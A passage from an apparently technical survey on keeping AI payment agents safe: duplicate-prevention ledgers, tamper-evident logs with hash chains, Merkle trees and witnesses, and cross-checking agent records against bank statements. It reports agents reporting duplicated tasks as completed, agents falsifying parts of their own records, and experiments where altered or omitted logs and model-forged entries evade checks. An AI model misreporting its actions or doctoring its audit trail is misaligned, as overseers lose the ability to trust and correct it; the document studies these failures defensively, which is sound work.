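Li also found that when a key was available for every type of request, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When a delayed first request and its retry had the same key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. When the first request had no key, 68% of 56 retries caused one, as did both retries with a changed key. In one of these two, the agent had added "-retry1" to the old key. Letting the executor choose the key, as CapLease does, therefore seems safer than leaving the choice to a language model.

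The bank also has to keep the key long enough to recognize a late retry. In the test scenario in *RetryBench* (2026), a service keeps keys for 24 hours. If the company used such a bank and its executor crashed on Friday evening, the bank would treat a retry with the same key on Monday as a new payment. After a delay this long, someone should check the bank statement before the executor tries again.

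Some requests are safe to repeat without a key because they have a condition attached. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026; a different Xu from the one behind CapLease) tested three operations whose responses were lost or delayed after the operation had taken effect. Simple systems without protection repeated the effect every time when they added an alert or updated a ticket. They never repeated it when they changed the state of a case only if it was still in its previous state, because the state had already changed by the second request. A company with its own payment service could similarly accept a transfer for invoice 1042 only while the invoice is marked unpaid.

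Preventing duplicate payments doesn't by itself tell the company whether the print shop received its money. Xu's full system gives each action a stable key and, after a failure, also checks with the receiving service whether the action took effect. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it produced no duplicates, compared with 117 for each of the simpler systems. Without this check, it still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action took effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had done so. CapLease instead gets the answer by retrying with the same key, which makes the bank return the earlier result.

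### How often agents ask again

To measure how often the problem might come up, Xu and colleagues gave agents 282 high-risk actions and simulated four uncertain outcomes. They used three model families and repeated each combination with three random seeds, which makes 282 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 10,152 runs. In 4,036 of these, or 39.8%, the agent proposed an equivalent action again:

| Uncertain outcome | Share of runs with a repeated request |
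|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behavior isn't specific to one of them.

These are repeated requests, which don't always lead to duplicate payments. A ledger can make a repeated request harmless, and an agent with access to the account may check it first. Li counted actual duplicates in 25,930 runs with simulated services, which the agents could query in most cases. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models in the main comparison caused a duplicate in 0.5% of the runs, mostly because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models did so in 18%.

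Li instructed the agents to perform each action exactly once, which real users may not think to do. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

Better models helped much less when checking couldn't resolve the fault. The six strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the first request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a single request twice. In the second case, the agent receives a normal success message, so it has no reason to check anything.

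Ordinary software below the model can also repeat a request that the model issued only once, because many programs automatically retry after a timeout. When Li added such retries, the share of faulty runs in which the request took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

The clerk probably wouldn't learn about the second payment from the agent. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

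### What other defenses let through

Xu and colleagues also compared CapLease with existing systems on 282 workflows. Progent enforces rules about which tools an agent may use and how. PACT tracks where each argument of a call came from, and AIRGuard checks the agent's authority at the time of the action. SUDP issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. The table gives the share of bad events that each system let through:

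| System | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | Fresh reissue | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without an authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
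| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figures reflect the systems' design more than the quality of their implementation. A system that doesn't record which approvals have been used has no basis for refusing a second request, so one test case would have shown as much as 282 did. SUDP is the most instructive example because its grants meet every requirement for single use, yet it still issues a second grant for the same confirmation.

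CapLease has the opposite weakness. It counts uses of an approval but doesn't check whether the action is authorized, so when it ran without an authority check, it let through every unauthorized first action.

The last row is probably the most useful result for a company that wants to build such a system. Server Ledger, also built by Xu and colleagues, is a plain version of CapLease with the same database and transitions. Its executor receives only a reference to the authorization record, instead of a signed document describing the authorization, and requests validation from the server for each step.

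Server Ledger prevented the same failures as CapLease, including fresh reissue, simultaneous use by eight executors and repeated use of one confirmation. The protection therefore comes from the shared database, and a better token format wouldn't replace it. CapLease's signed document can still be convenient if separate components need to read the authorization's limits, but a company that already stores approvals in a central database could add the uniqueness rule and the three states there.

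Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. With an idempotent receiving service, there were no duplicate effects, no excess admissions and no revived authorizations. They also tested budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and every legitimate budget could be used in full, so the ledger was not avoiding duplicates by refusing everything.

These tests assume that the ledger never returns to an earlier state. Suppose the company's database fails and an administrator restores last night's backup. If the backup contains the record for the $500 payment, the restored slot has the same key as before, and the bank can still recognize a repeat. But if the manager approved the payment after the backup, the record is gone. A new record would probably get a new number ν, and therefore a new key, and the bank would pay again. Xu and colleagues treat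 this as a failure of the trusted computing base, so their guarantee doesn't cover it.

The slowdown from this protection is harder to determine. In CapLease, the three steps take 0.92 milliseconds on average. The full system in the other Xu paper, which also seals its records and checks the receiving service, handled only about a seventh as many operations per second as a system without protection. That study didn't measure the parts separately, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown comes from preventing duplicates.

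### Is it a repeat or a second payment?

*Faramesh* uses a simpler defense based on the hash h of the canonical action. When the first request for h arrives, the gateway changes the entry for h from "none" to "pending" and then to a final decision, using a compare-and-swap for the last step. Later requests for h receive the same decision. In a test where 64 workers concurrently sent one million duplicate requests for a single action, the action never ran twice.

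All of these requests received the same decision, so something else has to keep the executor from acting on it more than once. The paper states the rule as

```
Execute(A) ⇔ decision = PERMIT and not Consumed(h)
```

but it defines "consumed" in two ways. In one place the term means that a final decision exists, and in another that the action has been executed. With the first meaning, the rule would block even the first transfer, because the decision is already final when the executor receives it. The second meaning must be the intended one.

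The test is good evidence that simultaneous requests don't cause a double payment, but it doesn't cover the lost acknowledgement. If the executor marks h as consumed before it calls the bank and then crashes, the print shop may never be paid. If it marks h afterwards, a crash between the two steps can lead to a second payment. CapLease's prepared state is meant to cover the interval between these steps.

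The hash also can't always distinguish a mistaken repeat from a second payment that the company wants. If the print shop sends a new invoice for $500, the invoice number changes and so does the hash. But suppose the print shop's bank returns the first transfer because of a temporary problem with the account, and the company wants to pay invoice 1042 again. The canonical action is the same as before, and the fields in *Faramesh* don't include a separate number for each payment, so the gateway would refuse the new transfer. A policy can allow repeats of an action, but then it also allows the agent's mistaken repeats.

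The gateway can also make the opposite error and treat a repeated request as a new action. This happens if the canonical form includes the agent's session as part of the actor, because an agent restarted in a new session then produces a different hash for the same request. CapLease avoids this by leaving the session out of σ.

Other designs have similar trouble with the choice of fields. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. An intended second payment can then go through in a later interval, but so can a retry of the first payment if it falls in the next interval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected input fields and returns the stored result when a key appears again. If the fields selected for a payment tool don't include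 the invoice number, the second of two $500 invoices goes unpaid, and the agent receives the first one's success message.

In CapLease, each approval by the manager is a new confirmation event, so a second approval creates a new authorization even if every detail of the transfer is the same. This seems right, since only a person at the company can know whether it wants to pay again. But the system has to recognize a single approval as a single event. If the page freezes and the manager presses the button twice, both presses must produce the same e_u, or the company will have two authorizations.

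She can also approve a second payment by mistake. After a lost acknowledgement, the agent might ask her for a new approval instead of reusing the old one. If she grants it, the print shop receives $1,000 even though all three limits hold, because each authorization has its own budget of one. An approval card that shows an unfinished payment for the same invoice would make this mistake less likely.

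### When equivalent requests look different

All of these defenses depend on determining whether two requests describe the same action. If the conversion to a canonical form is too strict, a reworded request counts as a new action and may evade the limit. If it's too loose, an approval for one payment could cover a different one, or the ledger could reject a legitimate payment as a repeat.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool cut the number of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 45 (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%). None of the pairs with different effects shared an identity. If the pairs were a random sample of real calls, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such collisions would still be about 0.9%.

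A rate of 0.9% is reassuring for accidental repeats but less so for attacks, because an attacker who finds one missed equivalence can use it every time. CapLease has a second barrier because it ties the manager's confirmation to σ. If a reworded request gets a different σ, the old confirmation shouldn't be valid for it, and the request should fail. A system that compares only hashes lacks this barrier, so one missed spelling of the amount could let through another $500.

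Xu and colleagues reject ambiguous calls instead of guessing what they mean. This is sensible for payments, but it requires someone to write and maintain rules for every high-risk tool. The ledger also protects only tools correctly labeled as having side effects.

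## How can a record changed after the event be detected?

Someone who wants to hide a fraudulent payment can edit the record afterwards. Cryptography can't stop them if they control the machine that stores the record. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Software can only make a change detectable, and how well it does so depends on who made the change and what other people have kept.

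### A chain of four records

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it. Let X1 to X4 be the canonical forms of four records about the $500 payment:

```
h0 = 64 zeros
h1 = H(h0 ‖ X1)    X1: agent proposes transfer, 500.00 USD, invoice 1042
h2 = H(h1 ‖ X2)    X2: finance manager approves transfer, 500.00 USD
h3 = H(h2 ‖ X3)    X3: gateway permits transfer
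h4 = H(h3 ‖ X4)    X4: bank accepts transfer
```

The recorder stores each record with its own hash and the previous record's hash. To detect a change, a verifier recomputes each hash from the record's content and the stored previous hash, and checks that the stored previous hash matches the hash of the record before it.

Suppose someone with access to the file changes the approved amount in record 2 to $5,000, perhaps to use the manager's approval as cover for a larger transfer. The result depends on how thorough they are:

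| What the attacker changes | Check that fails | Last hash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount in record 2 | Record 2 no longer matches h2 | h4 |
| The amount and the hash of record 2 | Record 3 still contains the old h2 | h4 |
| Also the previous hash stored in record 3 | Record 3 no longer matches h3 | h4 |
| The amount and every hash from record 2 onwards | None | A new value, h4′ |

Recomputing the hashes requires no secret and takes a fraction of a second. A verifier who receives only the finished file can't distinguish the log in the last row from an honest one. The only remaining trace is the final hash, which is now h4′ instead of h4, so anyone who wrote down h4 beforehand can detect the change.

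Removing the last record is even easier, because records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. According to the documentation of awdit, a small logging package, this is the edit someone would want to make just after doing something wrong. The package therefore keeps the latest hash in a separate file, which helps only if that person can't edit that file too.

### What signatures add

If the recorder signs every hash with a private key, an intruder who can edit the file without having the key can compute h2′, h3′ and h4′ but can't sign them. The intruder can still remove record 4 undetected, because the recorder's signature on h3 is genuine. HDP has the same gap at the end of its delegation chain.

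Signatures don't reveal changes made by the recorder's operator, who holds the signing key and can produce valid signatures for an altered record. The documentation of hark, an open-source recorder for agents, describes how an operator can discard a run, rewrite its events, sign the result and present it as the only run that happened.

A signature can still be evidence against the operator once someone outside the company has a copy. If an auditor receives a signed copy of the fourth hash, h4, on Monday and a signed log with a different fourth hash on Tuesday, the two signatures show that someone with the operator's key signed two versions of the same history.

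### Keys that the recorder erases

Schneier and Kelsey protect older records against a later intruder by giving each record its own secret key. Applied to the chain above, the recorder computes for record j:

```
tag_j   = MAC(A_j; h_j)
A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_j)
```

It then erases A_j. A trusted machine elsewhere receives the first key, A_1, when the log starts, and can derive all the others from it.

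After the fourth record, the recorder holds only A5. An intruder who takes over at this point can compute A6 and A7, but would have to reverse the hash function to get A2. They can change the approved amount and recompute h2, h3 and h4, but they can't produce the matching tags. The trusted machine derives A2 from A1 and finds that the tag on record 2 is wrong.

The keys also tie each record to its position. An intruder who removes record 4 needs A4 to write a replacement or a regular closing entry, but A4 no longer exists. The trusted machine detects the gap at its next contact, although it can't restore the missing record. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from A_j, so the intruder can't read the older entries.

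Records written after the takeover have no such protection, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. A record in progress is also unprotected if the intruder arrives before the recorder has erased its key. Erasure can also fail without anyone noticing. Many companies back up whole virtual machines, and a copy of the recorder's memory made before A2 was erased would still contain it.

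A dishonest operator can save A1 before the log starts. The scheme therefore protects against someone who breaks in after logging has started, but not against whoever installed the recorder. Schneier and Kelsey consider the scheme worthwhile only when the recorder lacks a reliable, constant connection to the trusted machine. With such a connection, the recorder can send each entry to that machine as soon as it is written. An agent that pays invoices is usually online, so the company may do better to copy entries immediately and use key erasure to protect them during outages.

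### Merkle trees and their two proofs

An auditor who has kept the hash h4 can recompute the chain and compare, but needs every record since the one in question. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million events, where proving that the log contains one randomly chosen event might take 800 MB with a hash chain but takes 3 KB with the paper's prototype.

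The prototype uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For the four payment records:

```
a = H(0 ‖ X1)   b = H(0 ‖ X2)   c = H(0 ‖ X3)   d = H(0 ‖ X4)
left = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)             right = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
root = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to see the manager's approval. The recorder sends X2 with an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes *a* and *right*. From these the auditor computes *b*, then *left*, then the root. If someone has changed the amount in X2, the computed root won't match the one the auditor already has.

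The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each additional level doubles the number of records that fit. Since 2^20 = 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach give an upper limit of two hashes per level, because their proofs also include the path to the newest record.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor received a root when the log had only two records. That old root was H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), the value called left above. When the auditor later receives the root for four records, the recorder also sends right, and the auditor checks whether

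```
H(1 ‖ old root ‖ right) = new root
```

If the operator has changed the approval in the meantime, the left half of the new tree has a different hash. The operator would then have to find a value of `right` that still satisfies the equation, which a collision-resistant hash function makes infeasible. The auditor doesn't need to read any of the four records.

The public logs of certificates that browsers use to check which key belongs to a website use both kinds of proof. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an experimental specification for such logs, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the signed timestamp is evidence of the log's misbehavior. The finance manager's phone could use a signed timestamp for her approval in the same way.

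In an extension by Crosby and Wallach that is useful for payments, each node of the tree also stores the largest transaction value beneath it, and the hashes cover these values. An auditor can then ask for all recorded transfers above $1,000 and verify that none is missing, because the proof shows that every skipped branch contains no transfer above that amount.

These proofs detect tampering only if someone asks for them. An operator who knows that a root won't be audited can falsify the records behind it. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can save effort by checking roots at random, since an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. If each root has a 5% chance of being audited, an operator who falsifies records behind 50 roots has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of escaping detection, but one who falsifies records behind a single root has a 95% chance. A company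 worried about one large fraudulent payment should therefore have every root that covers a large payment audited.

### Outside witnesses

An operator can also keep two logs. The company might show its bank a log with an approval for $500 and its auditor one with an approval for $5,000. Each log is consistent with its own earlier versions, so the bank and the auditor both receive valid proofs and can detect the deception only by comparing roots.

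A witness is a party outside the operator's control that routinely makes this comparison. The operator regularly sends it a checkpoint, a signed statement of the number of records and the current root. The example checkpoint in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for such witnesses, contains little more than the log's name, the record count (20,852,163) and one hash. The witness verifies that the new checkpoint is consistent with the previous one and adds its own signature. *CLL* (2026), an IETF draft specification from August, also allows the witness to keep the checkpoint without countersigning it. The stored checkpoint is enough to detect a later change, but a countersignature lets other people rely on the witness's check.

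A single witness could collude with the operator, so transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* recommends a quorum, in which readers accept a checkpoint only if N of M witnesses have signed it. If the company requires three of five, any two groups of three share at least one witness. An operator with two versions of the log would need that witness to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. Requiring four of five increases the overlap to at least three witnesses, so the scheme still works if two of the five are dishonest.

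Companies without access to a witness can use a cheaper method, suggested by Schneier and Kelsey, in which several recorders exchange their current hashes and write them into one another's logs. If someone later rewrites one log, it will no longer match the hashes stored in the others.

A witness can also work with a plain hash chain by storing the number of records and the latest hash, but it can't tell from the next pair of values whether the new chain extends the old one. Someone with the full log has to recompute the hash at the earlier position and compare it with the stored value. With a Merkle tree, the witness can check this itself by verifying a consistency proof, without receiving any records.

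### Changes between two checkpoints

Suppose the witness receives a checkpoint every day at 6 p.m. The four payment records date from Monday afternoon, and the company makes another payment at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, either an intruder takes over the recorder and its current keys, or the operator decides to cheat.

| Change | Chain with signatures | Erased keys | Daily witness |
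|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder rewrites Monday's approval | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Intruder rewrites Tuesday's 10 a.m. payment | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Intruder writes a false record at 4 p.m. | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Operator rewrites Monday's approval | Missed | Missed if the operator saved an early key | Detected |
| Operator rewrites Tuesday's 10 a.m. payment | Missed | Missed if the operator saved an early key | Missed |

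The witness misses the changes to Tuesday's payment because Monday's checkpoint doesn't cover it and Tuesday's checkpoint already contains the false version. More frequent checkpoints leave less time to change a record before a checkpoint covers it. At the extreme, the executor could wait for a witness's signature on each approval before it pays, much as Rhodes and Kang's executor waits for the recorder. The company couldn't then pay anyone while the witness is offline, so this seems reasonable only for large amounts.

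A company that uses both erased keys and witnesses misses only the false record from 4 p.m. and the operator's change to a payment that no checkpoint covers yet. To detect the false record, it has to compare the log with another source, such as the bank statement.

### How agent systems use these parts

Hash chains are the most common of these mechanisms in 2026 agent systems. In *Faramesh*, for example, each decision record contains the hash of the previous record.

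halo-record is a Python package by Brian Kuan that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Its chain follows the formula above, with the first previous hash set to 64 zeros, and anyone can verify it without a key. The documentation describes the package as an audit trail that the vendor runs but can't edit. This is true only with an outside witness, as the same documentation explains further down, since the operator of the recorder can delete a bad day and reseal the chain.

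The witness is optional and receives only the number of records and the latest hash, which don't reveal what the agent did. A witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service. He therefore has a commercial interest in arguing for outside witnesses, though the argument is sound. He said the project's users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

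halo-record's documentation presents the witness as a way to prove completeness, which goes too far. A witness can expose the deletion of a record that an earlier checkpoint covered, but an action that the recorder never wrote down changes neither the count nor the hash.

AgentBound, a framework described in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), puts two signatures on each receipt. The receipt contains the canonical action, the exact versions of the policies that applied, the individual judgments and the final decision. The agent signs it first. The enforcement service, which corresponds to the gateway, then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature. If the service's operator later changes an amount in the receipt from $500 to $5,000, the agent's signature no longer matches, and the operator can't create a valid replacement without the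 agent's key.

In the print-shop example, however, the same company probably runs both the agent and the service, so one administrator could obtain both keys. The agent's signature is also weak evidence of honest behavior, because a corrupted agent can sign harmful requests too. Such an agent may also refuse to sign a receipt for an action the service denied, so the service needs another way to record denials.

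The two signatures protect the content of a receipt but don't reveal that a receipt is missing. Kaul and colleagues rely on an append-only, tamper-evident ledger to detect missing receipts. They assume that this ledger exists and that the keys are uncompromised. They have published a plan for testing the framework but no results yet.

*aiAuthZ* addresses a conflict between audit records and privacy. If the clerk's messages contain personal data, the company may have to delete them, but deleting a record breaks the chain. The gateway therefore keeps the message text in encrypted form outside the hashed part of the record:

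```
row hash = H(previous hash, sequence number,
             decision, digest of the content, other fields)
```

When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted text and logs the deletion in a new entry. The row hash covers only the digest, so the chain still verifies. An auditor can confirm that the clerk sent a message and that the gateway allowed a transfer, but can no longer read the message.

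The paper describes the deleted text as unrecoverable, but someone could still recover it in two ways. The gateway encrypts all texts under one master key, so anyone with that key can read the copy in an old backup of the database. The digest also remains after the text is deleted, so someone could use it to check guesses. If the clerk's message was "pay invoice 1042", they could hash that sentence with different invoice numbers until the digest matched. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing, and deleting it with the text, would prevent this guessing.

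The verification tool in *aiAuthZ* reports the first break in the hash chain and distinguishes a missing sequence number, a wrong previous hash and a wrong row hash. The paper's own tests cover edits and deletions, and all of them pass. But the paper acknowledges that an administrator who rewrites the whole table can be caught only if someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere. The gateway has a function to retrieve that hash, and the company must arrange the external storage.

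### Keeping the recorder away from the agent

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The recorder and its keys therefore have to be outside the agent's control, as in the designs that treat the planner as untrusted.

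A hash chain can't detect a change that the agent makes to an entry before the recorder hashes it. In the simplest setup of halo-record, one line of code wraps the function that starts the agent, so the recorder runs in the same program as the agent. An agent that can run its own code there might replace the recorder or feed it a false tool call. The package would then seal the false entry, and the witness would store its hash like any other.

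For the print-shop payment, the recorder should run on a separate machine, or at least under an account the agent can't use. It should take the amount and the payee from the executor's actual request and from the bank's reply, and treat the agent's description as an unverified claim. The documentation for hark describes a similar design, in which the agent can't write to its own audit log or see the credentials it uses, and can reach the network only through the recorder.

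The agent also shouldn't be able to restart the recorder, because a restart could begin a new chain from 64 zeros and omit the old one. Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by registering each log with the trusted machine when the log starts, so that machine has a list of logs to request.

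## How can an action that was never recorded be detected?

Suppose the executor pays the print shop $500 twice, but the recorder writes down only the first transfer:

```
X1: agent proposes transfer, 500.00 USD, invoice 1042
X2: finance manager approves transfer, 500.00 USD
X3: gateway permits transfer
X4: bank accepts transfer
    (second transfer: no record)
```

The hash chain over these records is unbroken, every signature verifies, and a witness who stored the latest hash finds nothing wrong, because nobody has changed the record. These checks also pass if the money went to the attacker but the recorder wrote "print shop" into X4 at the time.

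*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and made the software falsify the record while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happen without an attacker. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the software rejects it and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified software, 19 records were missing tool calls the model had made, for this reason or a similar one. Such gaps seem less common in other coding agents. Of 365 unaltered records from five coding agents, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

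Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that let an outsider check the record without trusting the software that wrote it. This finding is less certain than the experimental results, because language models made the judgments by reading the source code and the human spot check didn't cover this question.

An attentive auditor might still hope to notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to separate readers:

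| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The people were volunteers, not professional auditors, and the researchers had refined the changes until a model couldn't identify them even with both versions side by side. Clumsier changes would be easier to find, but omissions are hard to notice even for an attentive reader because they leave no suspicious text behind. In a separate test, Claude judged 7 of 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek did worse, flagging 8 of 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

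### Comparing two records in both directions

The company needs a second record that someone else wrote. For the payment, it already has one in the bank statement.

Accountants test two properties of a set of books. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that every event has a record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies both to agents. Checking the company's log against the bank statement tests occurrence, and checking the statement against the log tests completeness:

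| Company's log | Bank statement | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| $500 to the print shop | $500 to the print shop | The records agree |
| No entry | $500 to the print shop | The log omits a transfer |
| $200 to a stationer | No entry | The log contains a false entry, or the transfer failed |
| $500 to the print shop | $500 to an unknown account | The log gives the wrong payee |

The comparison has to count transfers as well as match their details. If a program only asks whether the log contains a $500 transfer to the print shop, both transfers on the statement match the same entry, and the second payment goes unnoticed. For each kind of transfer x, let L(x) be its number of entries in the log and B(x) its number on the statement:

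```
B(x) > L(x): the log omits at least one transfer
B(x) < L(x): at least one log entry has no transfer behind it
```

Some differences are harmless. A transfer made on the last day of the month may appear on the next statement, and an executor that seals a record before each payment leaves an entry with no matching transfer if it crashes before making the payment.

Many actions leave no independent record like a bank statement, so Dai and colleagues created one for coding agents. They recorded the agent's traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. A separate process kept this record where the agent's software couldn't write to it. A program then looked for entries in this record that had no match in the agent's own record, and vice versa.

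In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though in 15 of those records it correctly reported calls that SWE-agent had dropped. An earlier test found 109 of 115 altered records, but with the exemptions named beforehand it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. That number fell to one only after the researchers read the records and added exemptions.

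They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the check made the counting mistake described above. A stricter version let each entry in the second record match only one entry in the agent's record, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

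A second record can also contain the same false information as the first. In another experiment, the software changed the output of a failed test to a pass before it reached either the model or the agent's record, so the recorded model traffic contained the false result too. The researchers had logged the test program's exit code separately, and it revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, if a faulty executor reports to both the planner and the recorder that it paid the print shop, a log of the model's conversation will match the recorder's entry, so the company has to find out from the bank who was paid.

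### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

A mismatch between two records doesn't always show who did what. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. Its policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission in the authorization server's records that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

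The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three emails, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four from the agent's account, and no grant authorized the fourth.

It's tempting to conclude that the agent violated the policy. But people also use this account, so one of them may have sent the fourth email. Zhao distinguishes three verdicts on a claim such as "every email the agent sent in March followed the policy":

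- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took an action covered by the claim and that this action violated the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the record of grants must be complete for the period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that no action is missing from the records, and every action followed the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that would settle the question.

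The fourth email alone leaves the claim undecidable. If the gateway had also recorded that the agent sent the email, and the record of grants was complete, the records would contradict the claim. In another of Zhao's examples, the server lost an hour of its log during a migration. An email from that hour has no grant in the surviving records, but a grant may have existed, so the claim is undecidable for that email too.

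One violation is enough to contradict a claim that every action was authorized, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action. Zhao proves that the agent's own log can't provide that evidence, even with signatures and witnesses. For example, an agent might send three emails in March, all with grants, or it might also send a fourth without a grant and leave it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the fourth email was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

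The proof only establishes a necessary condition. A gateway log is enough to support the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway.

Zhao's model also assumes that the people being audited may omit actions but never invent them. This is usually reasonable, since few people would add a violation to their own record. But someone who misused the shared account could add an entry to blame the agent, so it is safer for the gateway itself to identify the sender.

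### Why a logged confirmation is not an authorization

Another email in Zhao's example went to a press address. According to the agent's log, a user confirmed it in the chat window, and the gateway delivered it. The authorization server's log, assumed to be complete, contains no grant for it, so the email contradicts the claim despite the confirmation.

The confirmation shows only that the software logged a click under someone's account, because the agent's own interface wrote it. Likewise, if the finance manager's approval of the $500 transfer exists only in the agent's log, the company can't be sure the manager gave it, because the agent could have written the entry itself.

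The verdict means only that the firm broke its own rule about grants, so the user may still have wanted to send the email. Even a grant doesn't show whether the person who approved it understood what they were approving.

### Receipts signed by the receiver

The bank statement works as a second record because the bank took part in the payment but doesn't run the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, extends this idea to any service an agent calls. The proposed protocol, Sello, would work like this if the bank adopted it:

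1. The company gives the agent an authorization token that contains the company's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The agent presents the token when it requests the $500 transfer. The bank checks the token and makes or refuses the transfer.
3. The bank writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply.
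4. It encrypts this content with the company's key and signs the encrypted receipt with its own.
5. It submits the receipt to a public log whose entries outside witnesses help to protect against later changes.

```
receipt = Sign(bank's private key;
               header, Encrypt(company's public key; content))
```

The header identifies the bank's signing key and the log, and contains a hash of the token. The company computes the same hash, retrieves all matching receipts from the log, then verifies and decrypts them. If the agent paid the print shop twice, there should be two receipts, regardless of what the agent recorded in its own log.

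Outsiders can't read the content, but they can see from the header which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. A competitor could therefore count how often a particular token was used at the company's bank.

The standard content includes only the hash of the request, not the amount or the payee. If the agent hid the second request, the company would learn that a payment call succeeded at a certain time, but would have to ask the bank for the details. The format allows a service to add its own fields, and for payments it would make sense to add the amount and the payee.

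A bank that doesn't take part issues no receipts, and an empty log looks the same whether the agent was idle or busy. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The agent can also avoid receipts by choosing a service that doesn't issue them, or probably by using a credential without a token, such as the treasurer's open browser session. One suggestion is for selected services to send regular signals, so that a missing signal is suspicious. Nobody has built this, and whoever runs the agent could block the signals.

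A dishonest bank could sign a receipt for a transfer that never happened or omit the receipt for a real one. Figuera partly addresses this by comparing receipts from several services. For the payment, the print shop or its bank could confirm that the money arrived.

Even an honest bank can lose a receipt. Figuera recommends sending receipts to the log in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. If the bank's software crashes after the transfer but before sending the receipt, the receipt may never reach the log.

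Figuera's rule for removing duplicates can cause another omission. It treats two receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action type, request hash and reply hash, and their times fall in the same second. Two real $500 transfers could meet these conditions. A unique transaction number in each of the bank's replies would prevent this, because the reply hashes would then differ.

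The log can also omit receipts from its answer. A proof that the log contains one receipt doesn't show that the log returned all of them. The company could search the whole log itself or use several independent logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, although the first version of Sello doesn't include this.

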